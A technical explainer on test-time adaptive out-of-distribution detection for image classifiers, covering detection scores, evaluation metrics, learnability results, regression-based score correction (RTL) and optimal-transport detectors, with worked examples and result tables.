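# Test-time adaptive out-of-distribution detection

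## What out-of-distribution detection is and why test inputs might help

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data, so that the model can decline to answer instead of guessing. Researchers study it mostly in image classification, though the problem also arises with text, audio and medical scans. In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the classes and conditions of the training data, while OOD inputs, or outliers, come from outside those classes and should be rejected. Most detectors apply a fixed rule to each input separately. Test-time adaptive detectors also use the other unlabelled inputs that arrive once the model is in use.

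An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on, even when the input belongs to none of them. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard research dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 will still divide its probability among those ten classes when the photograph shows a house number. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that assigned a probability of 0.99 to one of its classes for a house-number image, compared with 1.0 for a genuine CIFAR-10 image. The 0.99 on its own gives no sign that the image falls outside the ten classes.

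House numbers should be among the easier outliers to detect. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, classes them as far outliers for CIFAR-10, along with handwritten digits and textures. Its near outliers are photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles, which resemble the training images much more closely. The benchmark also counts a blurred photograph of a dog as ID if "dog" is a training class, so a detector that flags anything new will reject some inputs it should accept.

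### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for an input $x$, with higher values meaning that the input is more like the training data, and accepts the input as ID if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ for some threshold $\lambda$. Many scores are computed from the input's feature, the vector that the network produces for it, usually just before the final layer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) follows the common practice of setting $\lambda$ so that 95% of ID inputs pass. This requires no outliers, which helps because nobody knows in advance what the outliers will look like.

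The detector can err by accepting an outlier or by flagging an ID input. The missed-outlier rate, usually written FPR95, is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs flagged as outliers. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random outlier, with ties counting half, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

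FPR stands for "false positive rate", and papers disagree about which class is positive. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, treats ID inputs as positive, as do Sun and colleagues. Their FPR95 is the share of outliers missed when 95% of ID inputs are accepted. Version 1.5 reversed the convention and treats outliers as positive, as *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) had already done. Its FPR95 measures false alarms, the share of ID inputs flagged as outliers when 95% of outliers are detected. *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2024 survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues, defines FPR95 as the share of outliers accepted but calls it a measure of "false alarms". Anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check each paper's definition.

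All of these rates ignore how common outliers are. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers, writes the stream of test inputs as a mixture,

$$P_{\text{test}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{ID}} + \pi\,P_{\text{OOD}},$$

where the contamination rate $\pi$, the share of outliers in the stream, is unknown. A detector with excellent rates can still produce mostly false alarms if $\pi$ is small enough.

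### Three post-hoc scores

Post-hoc detectors are fixed scoring rules applied to a trained model. Work on adaptation repeatedly uses three of them as baselines or starting points.

The oldest is the maximum softmax probability. A classifier with $K$ classes outputs $K$ real numbers, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The score is the largest:

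$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_y \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that a classifier's top probability is a poor measure of confidence but is useful for ranking inputs. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, but real digits tended to get higher values, and the AUROC for telling the two apart was 90%.

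Softmax discards some information: adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The energy score keeps the overall size of the logits. Liu and colleagues define the energy $E(x)$ so that it is low for familiar inputs, and use its negative as the score:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}.$$

The temperature $T$ is a constant, and at $T=1$ the score is close to the largest logit. The score was 7.11 for the house-number image and 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image, whereas their softmax probabilities were almost equal, at 0.99 and 1.0.

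Sun and colleagues ignore the logits and measure distance. They scale every feature to length one, store the features of all training images, and find the $k$-th closest stored feature to the new input's feature $z$:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2 .$$

They used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10. On one network with ordinary CIFAR-10 training, the average missed-outlier rate over five outlier datasets was 57.67% for maximum softmax probability, 38.02% for energy and 29.15% for nearest-neighbour distance. This ordering can change with the dataset. Energy had a lower AUROC than softmax on texture images in Liu and colleagues' own experiments, and Zhang and colleagues found no detector that performed best on every dataset in their benchmark.

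### Where adaptive detectors differ

The nearest-neighbour score already compares an input with other inputs, but only with a fixed store of training inputs. Lu and colleagues distinguish post-hoc methods, which score each test sample independently, from test-time adaptive methods, which use information shared among test samples. A post-hoc method's result for one sample doesn't depend on what else arrives, whereas an adaptive detector can accept an image on Monday and reject the identical image on Friday because of the inputs it received in between.

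The survey then separates adaptive methods by whether they alter the model. Some continue to train the network on unlabelled test inputs, often with pseudo-labels, the detector's own guesses treated as if they were true labels. Others leave the network alone and add a memory of test features, or a small correction module, on top of it. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) gives the usual objections to updating the weights: it slows the system down and can damage accuracy on ID inputs when the stream keeps changing. (That paper calls its own method "post-hoc" because the classifier stays frozen. It uses the test stream, so by the survey's line it is adaptive.)

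Detectors also differ in when they must decide. Some have the whole test set and can examine every input before deciding on any, which would suit a laboratory sorting an archive of scans. An online detector has to decide as inputs arrive, one by one or in small batches, so it makes its earliest decisions with very little test data. Lu and colleagues place most adaptive methods in the online group.

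### What ID data alone cannot teach

The theoretical case for looking at test inputs starts from *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022). The longer journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), considers a learner that receives $n$ labelled ID examples and no outliers, and returns a rule. OOD detection is learnable for a family of ID–outlier pairs if the rule's expected error approaches that of the best available rule as $n$ grows, at a common rate for every pair in the family. Detection is not learnable if the family contains all possible pairs, except in the trivial case where the learner has no real choice between accepting and rejecting.

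The argument turns on a necessary condition. Write $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ and $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ for the error of a rule $h$ on ID inputs and on outliers. Since the learner's data carry no information about the share of outliers $\alpha$, its rule has to be nearly optimal for every $\alpha$ at once, which requires

$$\inf_h \left[(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)\right] = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

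If we ignore the classification of ID inputs, a rule that accepts everything makes no ID errors and a rule that rejects everything misses no outliers, so the right-hand side is zero. Where the two distributions overlap, no single rule does both, so the left-hand side is positive and the condition fails.

Fang and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for distributions that never overlap, under mild conditions on the available rules. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives more exact conditions. If ID inputs and outliers occupy separate regions with no minimum distance between them, detection can remain unlearnable because a finite sample is compatible with too many different ID regions. This holds even under a weaker definition of learnability, in which the number of examples needed may differ between pairs of ID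 and outlier distributions. If a fixed minimum distance separates the regions, detection becomes learnable in that weaker sense, and in the stronger sense too if the ID region also has bounded diameter. This fits the experience that far outliers are easier to detect than near ones.

Lu and colleagues cite the impossibility result as a foundation for adaptive methods, as do Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, which introduced the adaptive detector AdaODD. The result is a reason to look for more information, but it doesn't cover adaptive detectors, because the learner in the theorem never sees the test stream. It also doesn't guarantee that unlabelled test inputs supply the missing information. They would if, for example, ID inputs kept the same distribution and outliers fell elsewhere, because any region with many test inputs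 and no training data would then have to contain outliers. This still requires assumptions about the outliers, and it adds the assumption that the ID data is stable. The theorem also doesn't rule out fixed detectors that work well on the restricted kinds of outlier found in a given deployment.

### A worked example with two bell curves

AdaODD stores the features of test inputs for later comparisons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues motivate it with a one-dimensional example. ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Large values are suspicious, so the detector flags every input above a cut-off, which corresponds to using the score $S(x) = -x$.

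A designer with only ID data might choose a cut-off of 1.96, the familiar 95% limit. About 53% of outliers lie above it, so the detector misses nearly half. Lowering the cut-off to 1.35 changes the rates as follows.

| Cut-off | Outliers caught | ID inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 53% | 97.5% |
| 1.35 | 90% | 91% |

The paper puts the drop in ID acceptance at four percentage points, from 95% to 91%. But the 95% figure uses both tails of the bell curve, while the 91% figure uses only one. With a one-sided cut-off for both, the drop is about six points. The trade-off still looks worthwhile.

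Moving the cut-off does not change the standard metrics, because they depend only on how the score orders the inputs. In this example, AUROC is 96% and the missed-outlier rate at 95% ID acceptance is 24%. (FPR95 can mean this rate or the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of outliers, which would be 12% here.) An adaptive method can improve these metrics only by reordering inputs, as AdaODD does, and this example does not illustrate that benefit.

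Finding the better cut-off, 1.35, also required knowledge of the outliers. In the accompanying simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave the detector a set of true outliers before testing began. A deployed detector gets a mixed stream without labels, and the better cut-off depends on things that cannot be observed directly in that stream.

One is the contamination rate. If half of 1,000 inputs are outliers, lowering the cut-off from 1.96 to 1.35 reduces total errors from about 247 to 93. If only 50 are outliers, the same change raises errors from about 47 to 89, because it adds more false alarms than it catches extra outliers. The higher cut-off is then better, unless missing an outlier is considerably worse than raising a false alarm.

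Guessing the labels does not solve this problem. With 50 outliers in 1,000 inputs, about 27 outliers and 24 ID inputs are above 1.96, so nearly half of the inputs that the detector labels as outliers are ID. The true outliers above 1.96 are also unrepresentative. They average about 2.37, compared with 2 for all outliers, and they exclude the outliers between 1.35 and 1.96, which are the extra ones the lower cut-off would catch.

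The inputs themselves can also change over time, which is called drift. An excess of values near 2 could mean that outliers have arrived or that a new camera has shifted the ID inputs, and the two cases require opposite corrections. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) constructs two such cases with identical unlabelled streams, so no amount of unlabelled data is enough to distinguish them.

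The practical damage can be large. In a test on fake speech, *When Normality Shifts* (2026) reports that a threshold reset from the stream's own scores caught 70.7% of fakes when it was computed on a clean stream, but 17.2% when fakes made up 5% of the stream. Zhang and colleagues tested a different rule, which scores an input by comparing its distances to known ID features and to outlier features. Given a sample of true outliers, the rule missed 0.91% of outliers on average across four datasets. When it collected the sample from its own low-confidence test inputs instead, it missed 99.77%. Its AUROC fell to 1.82%, far below chance, because it almost always rated outliers as more ID-like than ID inputs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the outlier store, which was empty at the start of the test and then collected wrong entries.

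## Correcting scores by regression over a batch

Regression methods use a batch of test inputs without guessing which are outliers. They score every input with a post-hoc detector, fit a linear function of the features to those scores, and use the fitted values as the new scores. If an outlier's score is much higher than a fit to the rest of the batch would give, the regression lowers it.

*A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this idea as ETLT, for "embarrassingly simple test-time linear training". *Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, CVPR 2024) renamed it RTL and added a theorem. Both papers use the same basic regression.

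### The fit

Let $s_i$ be the detector's score for input $i$ and $z_i$ its feature, a vector of $d$ numbers. RTL assumes

$$s_i = z_i^\top \beta + \varepsilon_i,$$

where the weights $\beta$ are the same for all inputs and $\varepsilon_i$ is the detector's error. Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors. With the features as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and the scores in a vector $s$, the solution and the new scores are

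$$\hat\beta = (Z^\top Z)^\dagger Z^\top s, \qquad \hat s_i = z_i^\top \hat\beta.$$

The symbol $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists and is still defined when features are redundant. The method does not change the network and needs no training data.

To illustrate the correction, suppose each feature has two entries, a constant 1 and a number $x$, so the fit is a straight line.

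| Input | $x$ | Original score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | −3 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Outlier | −2 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Outlier | −1 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| ID | 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ID | 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| ID | 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

$Z^\top Z$ is diagonal with entries 6 and 28, and $Z^\top s = (4.2,\ 1.4)$, so $\hat\beta = (0.70,\ 0.05)$ and the new score is $0.70 + 0.05x$. The overconfident outlier at $x=-2$ falls from the highest score in the batch to the second lowest, and AUROC rises from 67% to 100%. The fitted scores are also closer together. A threshold of 0.60 accepts one outlier before the fit and two after it, so the user has to set a new threshold on the fitted scores.

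Fan and colleagues expect a linear function to fit because the classifier's last layer computes the logits as linear functions of the feature, and the score is a function of the logits. The approximation is rough, however. *Appendix of Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports significance tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Every test is significant, but with about 60,000 inputs even a weak relation would be significant. The test statistics imply that the features explain 36–47% of the variance in the softmax score and 54–62% of the variance in the energy score, depending on the outlier dataset, and RTL treats the remaining variance as error.

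### Removing badly fitting points

A few very wrong scores can distort a least-squares line. RTL++ therefore gives each input its own correction $\gamma_i$ and solves

$$\min_{\beta,\gamma} \sum_i \left[\tfrac12 \left(s_i - z_i^\top\beta - \gamma_i\right)^2 + \lambda |\gamma_i|\right].$$

The penalty on $|\gamma_i|$ makes this a lasso, a type of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Only inputs far from the common linear trend get a large $\gamma_i$. Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and is not the detection threshold. RTL++ first scales the features to length one and reduces their dimension. It then eliminates $\beta$ algebraically, which leaves a standard lasso in $\gamma$ alone. After solving this lasso, it refits $\beta$ on a set percentage of inputs, those with the smallest $|\gamma_i|$, and uses the new $\beta$ to score the whole batch.

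In the example, dropping the overconfident outlier and refitting would lower its new score further, from 0.60 to 0.44. But a point far from the line doesn't always have a wrong score. The outlier at $x=-1$, which the detector had rightly scored low, lies just as far from the original line on the other side.

The percentage of inputs to keep is also hard to choose without labels. The 2022 paper kept 80% on ImageNet, and with softmax scores the filter gave slightly worse results than plain regression did. Fan and colleagues suggested that the linear relation there was already strong, so filtering only discarded useful data. The 2024 paper kept 90% or 95% and found a small gain. On CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, results first improved as the filter removed more inputs, then got worse.

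### The online version

The formula for $\hat\beta$ uses the batch only through $Z^\top Z$ and $Z^\top s$, and both are sums over inputs. An online detector can therefore keep a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$, both starting at zero. For each new batch it

1. adds the batch's $Z^\top Z$ to $A$ and its $Z^\top s$ to $b$,
2. computes $\hat\beta = A^\dagger b$,
3. scores the current batch with the new weights.

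It can then discard the features. For a network with 2,048 features, the two sums take up 16.79 MB however long the stream runs, according to *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, whereas the nearest-neighbour detector's store of ImageNet training features takes more than 10 GB. But the sums count old and new inputs equally, so the weights respond slowly to drift after a long run.

### Results

For the CIFAR tests, Fan and colleagues mixed the ID test images with 2,000 outliers from each of six datasets in turn and averaged the results over ten trials. For ImageNet, they used 50,000 ID images and four outlier datasets, also one at a time. The base scores included softmax, energy and ODIN, which alters each image slightly to raise its top softmax probability and then scores the altered image. The table gives missed-outlier rates in per cent, with the regression run over the full test set.

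| Test | Base score | Original | RTL | RTL++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 51.37 | 12.30 | 13.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 32.98 | 18.01 | 16.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 35.77 | 37.94 | 35.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 80.21 | 51.63 | 43.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 73.46 | 60.63 | 58.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 74.55 | 51.87 | 51.73 |
| ImageNet | Softmax | 76.96 | 46.85 | 45.97 |
| ImageNet | Energy | 71.03 | 57.43 | 56.06 |
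| ImageNet | ODIN | 72.99 | 53.57 | 54.09 |

RTL improves softmax enough to turn it from the weakest of the three base scores into the best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Access to the whole test set does not fully explain this improvement. Three general-purpose outlier-detection methods, which look for unusual points in a dataset, reached AUROCs of only 56–62% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.01% for RTL on softmax scores. Those methods are designed for outliers that are rare and scattered, but the outliers here made up about a sixth of the inputs and formed their own clusters. RTL also starts from the classifier's scores, which already rank most ID inputs above most outliers.

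ODIN on CIFAR-10 is the clear failure. AUROC fell from 90.96% to 86.10%, and RTL++ recovered only about one point of the loss. The damage varied by dataset: AUROC fell from 84.57% to 72.08% on textures but rose from 93.29% to 95.08% on iSUN, a set of scene photographs. Fan and colleagues don't explain the failure. One possible cause is that ODIN scores the altered image while the regression uses the features of the original. That can't be the whole explanation, because ODIN altered the CIFAR-100 images in the same way and RTL improved its results there. (On ImageNet the alteration was set to zero, so that test says little about it.)

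On CIFAR-10 with softmax scores, online RTL's missed-outlier rate was 15.06% in batches of 32 and 14.16% in batches of 1,024. Batch size has little effect because the method carries its sums over from one batch to the next. The total number of inputs seen so far matters much more.

The CIFAR network has 128 features. When there are fewer inputs than independent features, the regression can reproduce every score exactly, so it corrects nothing. With slightly more inputs, the correction can do harm. *Appendix of Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that with 200 ID inputs and 40 outliers, softmax AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.43 points, although the missed-outlier rate improved. With 500 and 100, AUROC rose by 2.22 points. An online detector therefore has an early period when the correction is absent or harmful, and the 15.06% figure averages that period with thousands of later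 inputs. A network with 2,048 features would probably need many more inputs before the correction helped.

### What the theorem guarantees

Fan and colleagues prove that RTL can recover a perfect ranking under two assumptions:

- For some true weights $\beta$, every ID input's value of $z^\top\beta$ exceeds every outlier's by more than a margin $t>0$.
- The errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and identically distributed with mean zero. They are also sub-Gaussian with parameter $\nu^2$, which roughly means that large errors are as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\nu$.

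Let $n$ be the number of inputs and $r$ the rank of $Z$, the number of independent directions in the features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted scores rank every ID input above every outlier if

$$\frac{t}{\nu} > \min\left\{2\sqrt{2\log(n/\delta)},\; 2\sqrt{2r\log(2r/\delta)}\right\}.$$

The fitted scores equal $Z\beta + H\varepsilon$, where $H = Z(Z^\top Z)^\dagger Z^\top$ and $\varepsilon$ is the vector of errors in the original scores. The ranking is correct if every entry of $H\varepsilon$ is smaller than $t/2$ in absolute value. For the first bound, the proof uses only the fact that these entries are no more variable than the original errors. But the original errors satisfy the same bound, so whenever the first condition holds, the detector's original scores already have the same guarantee without the regression.

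Only the second bound can show an advantage for RTL, and it is smaller than the first only when $n > \delta(2r/\delta)^r$. For $\delta = 0.05$, this requires more than 320 inputs if $r=2$ and more than 16 billion if $r=5$. Fan and colleagues argue that $r$ should be small because features lie close to a low-dimensional surface, and they show that two dimensions roughly describe the features of ImageNet and one outlier dataset. But the theorem uses the exact rank, which is usually much higher, so for realistic networks it doesn't show that the regression improves anything.

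A better argument is the standard result that regression multiplies the variance of the error in $\hat s_i$ by $h_{ii}$, the $i$-th diagonal entry of $H$. These entries average $r/n$. With 128 features and 12,000 inputs, the average is about 1%, so a typical error shrinks to about a tenth of its size. This also explains why small batches get little or no correction.

This argument still depends on the errors being unrelated to the features, which is doubtful. The last layer computes softmax and energy scores from the feature, so the error is itself a function of the feature. Similar outliers therefore get similar errors, which won't cancel as more of these outliers are added. If the outliers at $x=-3$ and $x=-2$ in the six-input example both score 0.99, the slope becomes slightly negative and AUROC falls from 33% to 0%, because the regression fits the shared error as if it were the trend.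 *Appendix of Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows a similar problem with real images, where RTL wrongly raised the scores of some plants and scenes whose backgrounds resembled those of ID images.

### Batches without outliers

The regression uses no information about outliers, so in a batch of ID inputs it fits whatever makes some of them score higher than others, such as how typical they are of their class. The three ID inputs in the example would give a slope of 0.10, and the line would assign an outlier at $x=-2$ a correctly low score of 0.42. If the same three scores ran in the opposite order, the outlier would get 1.22, higher than any ID input. The correction works for outliers only if they lie in the direction of the harder ID inputs.

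Experiments with different contamination rates suggest that this often happens. In samples of 5,000 inputs from CIFAR-10, RTL raised softmax AUROC by 6.08 points when 10% were outliers and by 3.36 points when half were, but lowered it by 1.66 points when 90% were. The gain was largest with the fewest outliers, so much of it may come from the ID inputs. With energy scores on CIFAR-100, RTL instead lowered AUROC by 0.34 points at 10% outliers and raised it by 3.98 points at 60%.

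A simple control would help separate the two effects by fitting the weights on ID inputs only, freezing them, and applying them to the test set. If this post-hoc detector performed as well as RTL, there would be little reason to adapt. Neither paper includes this comparison or tests a contamination rate below 5%. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes rare outliers arriving in bursts as the standard situation in production monitoring. Many batches would then contain no outliers, and online RTL would enter each burst with weights fitted almost entirely to ID inputs.

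### One foreign dataset at a time

The theorem also assumes that a linear function separates ID inputs from outliers perfectly. Fan and colleagues observed that the two are nearly linearly separable in the usual benchmarks, which mix ID images with images from one other dataset. Two datasets can differ in framing, resolution or image processing as well as in content, and a linear function could use any of these differences to separate them.

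This may matter. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) cites work by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found that widely used outlier datasets for ImageNet include images of objects from ImageNet's own classes. In some cases, these make up more than half of the images. Many of the images should therefore count as ID, so a method that separated such a dataset perfectly from ImageNet would be recognising the dataset. Random noise is an extreme case of outliers that look alike. On ImageNet, Softmax missed 99.60% of uniform-noise images, and RTL missed 0.01%.

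RTL improved softmax results for every combination of the four ImageNet outlier datasets, which is some evidence that it can handle outliers from more than one source. However, two of the four datasets consist of scenes, so the mixtures were less varied than they might seem. DART, the detector in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, also relies on one direction that separates ID inputs from outliers. It performed well on a mixture of two outlier datasets, but its AUROC fell to 68.08% with five. A linear score can't rank ID inputs above all outliers when the outliers lie on both sides of them, and a wider mixture makes this more likely.

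*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* argues that the setting usually limits which outliers appear: a car's camera may see an unfamiliar type of vehicle, but not a medical scan. This makes a single direction more plausible. But the unfamiliar vehicle comes through the same camera as the familiar ones, so the regression can't rely on differences between datasets. The closest test of this case in the RTL experiments is probably ImageNet-O, a set of natural photographs chosen to be hard to tell from ImageNet's classes. RTL lowered softmax's missed-outlier rate there only from 94.30% to 87.20%. The gain was also small in the DART paper's re-test of RTL on the usual outlier datasets with a different ImageNet network, where RTL missed 42.30% of outliers and softmax missed 44.64%.

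## Comparing a whole batch with the known classes

Regression uses a batch to correct a detector's existing scores. Other methods treat the batch as a sample from a distribution, compare it with the training data as a whole, and look for the inputs that account for the difference.

### Likelihoods that depend on the batch

An early method of this kind, from *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019), addressed a problem with generative models, which learn a probability distribution over images. These models can assign high likelihoods to outliers, which should have low ones. A model trained on CIFAR-10 gave house-number images a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own test images, and its likelihood had an AUROC of 7% as a detection score.

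They attribute the failure to models that cannot fit the data exactly. Suppose all training values lie near −1 or 1, and the model can only fit a single bell curve. The best fit is centred on 0, so the model gives its highest likelihood to a value that never occurs in training.

Song and colleagues' remedy uses batch normalisation, a common network layer that subtracts a mean from its inputs and divides by a standard deviation. During training, the layer computes both from the current batch. At test time, it normally uses stored values from the training data, but they computed them from the test batch instead. The table shows the effect in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

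| Test images | Stored values | Batch's own values |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ID) | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| House numbers (outliers) | 2.44 | 11.10 |

A batch of ID images has almost the same mean and spread as the training data, so its likelihood changes little. A batch of house numbers has a different mean and spread, and its likelihood falls sharply. In a simplified version of the bell-curve case that Song and colleagues work through, the outliers' likelihood also falls but stays above that of the ID data, so the change in likelihood is a better signal than its level.

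The detector measures this change for each image. It places the image in a batch of 64 that mixes training and test images, then computes the image's likelihood twice, once with test images making up 10% of the batch and once with 90%. It treats a large difference between the two likelihoods as a sign of an outlier. AUROC for house numbers rose to a rounded 100%.

In these experiments, however, the test images in a batch were either all outliers from the same dataset or all ID. The results therefore show that the method can tell a batch of outliers from a batch of ID images, which is easier than picking outliers out of a mixed batch. All images in a batch share one mean and one standard deviation, so outliers would probably also disturb the likelihoods of the ID images next to them. Detection also gets worse with fewer test images. When test images made up at most 15% of the batch, or about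 ten images, AUROC was still 92% for house numbers but fell from 98% to 74% for ImageNet photographs.

### The cheapest way to move one set of points onto another

Optimal transport can show how much each input contributes to the difference between two distributions. Each test input is like a pile of sand and each known class is like a hole, with just enough sand to fill all the holes. A transport plan lists how much sand goes from each pile to each hole. The optimal plan minimizes the total of each amount multiplied by the distance it moves.

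Let test input $j$ hold an amount $q_j$, let class $i$ take an amount $p_i$, and let $C_{ij}$ be the distance between them. The optimal plan $P$ solves

$$\min_{P \geq 0} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = q_j, \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = p_i.$$

In this example, class A is at (0, 0) and class B is at (10, 0). The batch has ID inputs at (1, 0) and (9, 0) and an outlier at (5, 12). Each input holds two units, and each class takes three.

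| Input | Distance to A | Distance to B | Units to A | Units to B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, (1, 0) | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ID, (9, 0) | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Outlier, (5, 12) | 13 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 26 |

The ID inputs fill most of their own classes, and the outlier fills the remaining space in both at a high cost.

If a second class A input at (−1, 0) replaces the class B input, class B must still receive three units. The outlier supplies two of them, and the ID input at (1, 0) can supply the third at the lowest cost, so it now sends half its sand to the wrong class. Its cost rises from 2 to 10 although the input hasn't changed. An outlier halfway between the classes, at (5, 0), would also cost 10 in this batch, so the cost could not distinguish it from the ID input.

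Exact plans take a long time to compute for large sets, so the detectors below add a term that rewards spreading the sand. The solution then has the form $P_{ij} = a_i\, e^{-C_{ij}/\lambda}\, b_j$, where $\lambda$ controls the amount of spreading. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the factors by rescaling the class totals and the input totals in turn until both are right. The share of input $j$ that goes to class $i$ is

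$$\pi_{i|j} = \frac{P_{ij}}{q_j} = \frac{a_i\, e^{-C_{ij}/\lambda}}{\sum_k a_k\, e^{-C_{kj}/\lambda}}.$$

This is a softmax over distances with an extra weight $a_i$ for each class. The other inputs affect these shares only through the weights, which rise for classes that would otherwise get too little and fall for those that would get too much.

Dropping the fixed class totals makes the weights equal, so the other inputs in the batch no longer affect an input's score. *Geometry over Density* (2026) uses transport in this way, from a single test feature $z$ to a set of ID reference features $z_i$, so its detector is fixed. Its score is a smoothed nearest-neighbour distance, which becomes $T\log\sum_i e^{-\lVert z - z_i\rVert_2/T}$ when the sign is reversed so that higher means more ID-like.

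### From a plan to a score

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport*, match test inputs with individual training images instead of classes. They expect an ID input to send most of its mass to a few similar training images, and an outlier to spread its mass widely because nothing matches it well. Entropy measures the spread, so the score is

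$$S(x_j) = \sum_i \pi_{i|j} \log \pi_{i|j},$$

the negative entropy of the input's shares. In the first batch of the example, both ID inputs have an entropy of 0 and the outlier has 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. In the second batch the outlier sends everything to class B and has an entropy of 0, while the ID input at (1, 0) has 1 bit. The score then ranks them the wrong way round, because entropy ignores how far the mass travels. Three inputs and an exact plan exaggerate the problem, but a skewed batch can cause it at any size.

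On a full test set with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, the score reached an AUROC of 80.56% on an ordinarily trained network, compared with 76.94% for nearest-neighbour distance. The gap was wider on a network trained to pull images of the same class together, where the score reached 84.22% and nearest-neighbour distance reached 70.10%. Removing the transport step lowered the score's AUROC on this second network to 54.35%, barely above chance.

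*Prototype-Based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents POT, which represents each class by its prototype, the mean feature of its training images. This reduces computation because there are far fewer classes than training images. The basic score is the negative of the input's contribution to the total transport cost, $-\sum_i C_{ij}P_{ij}$, so it takes distance into account.

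Outliers close to a known class still have low costs. POT therefore creates a virtual outlier for each prototype $\eta_i$ by drawing a line from the prototype through the batch's mean feature $M$ and continuing beyond it:

$$\eta_i^* = \eta_i + \omega(M - \eta_i), \qquad \omega > 1.$$

Any outliers in the batch pull $M$ towards them, which moves the virtual outliers further in that direction. POT computes a second plan from the test inputs to these virtual outliers, and the final score is the transport cost under the second plan minus the cost under the first. In the first batch of the example, $M$ is (5, 4), and with $\omega=2$ the virtual outliers are at (10, 8) and (0, 8). The true outlier is much closer to them than to the classes, so its score is about −13, while both ID inputs score about +14.

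POT missed 44.28% of near outliers on CIFAR-100, compared with 54.23% for the best of 21 earlier detectors. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, POT's AUROC was ten points above the best competitor's on one set of near outliers, SSB-hard. On the other set, NINCO, its AUROC was 78.13%, slightly below the 79.98% achieved by maximum softmax probability.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *OT-DETECTOR*, do without training images. They use CLIP, a network that places images and matching captions close together in one feature space, and transport the test images to the names of the known classes. Each test image holds $1/n$ of the mass in a batch of $n$, and each of the $K$ classes takes $1/K$. The score combines the largest amount that an image sends to any class with the image's cost:

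$$S(x_j) = \alpha \max_i P_{ij} + (1-\alpha)\left(1 - \sum_i P_{ij}C_{ij}\right).$$

Before transport, the method also takes 256 random crops from each image, discards those that CLIP assigns to a different class from the whole image, and averages the features of the 20 clearest. This step handles each image separately.

### What a small batch does

OT-DETECTOR depends heavily on batch size. The table gives its average missed-outlier rate over four outlier datasets, with ImageNet as ID data.

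| Batch size | Outliers missed |
|---|---|
| 16 | 60.35% |
| 128 | 42.76% |
| 256 | 39.58% |
| 512 | 36.22% |
| 1,024 | 32.67% |
| 2,048 | 28.96% |
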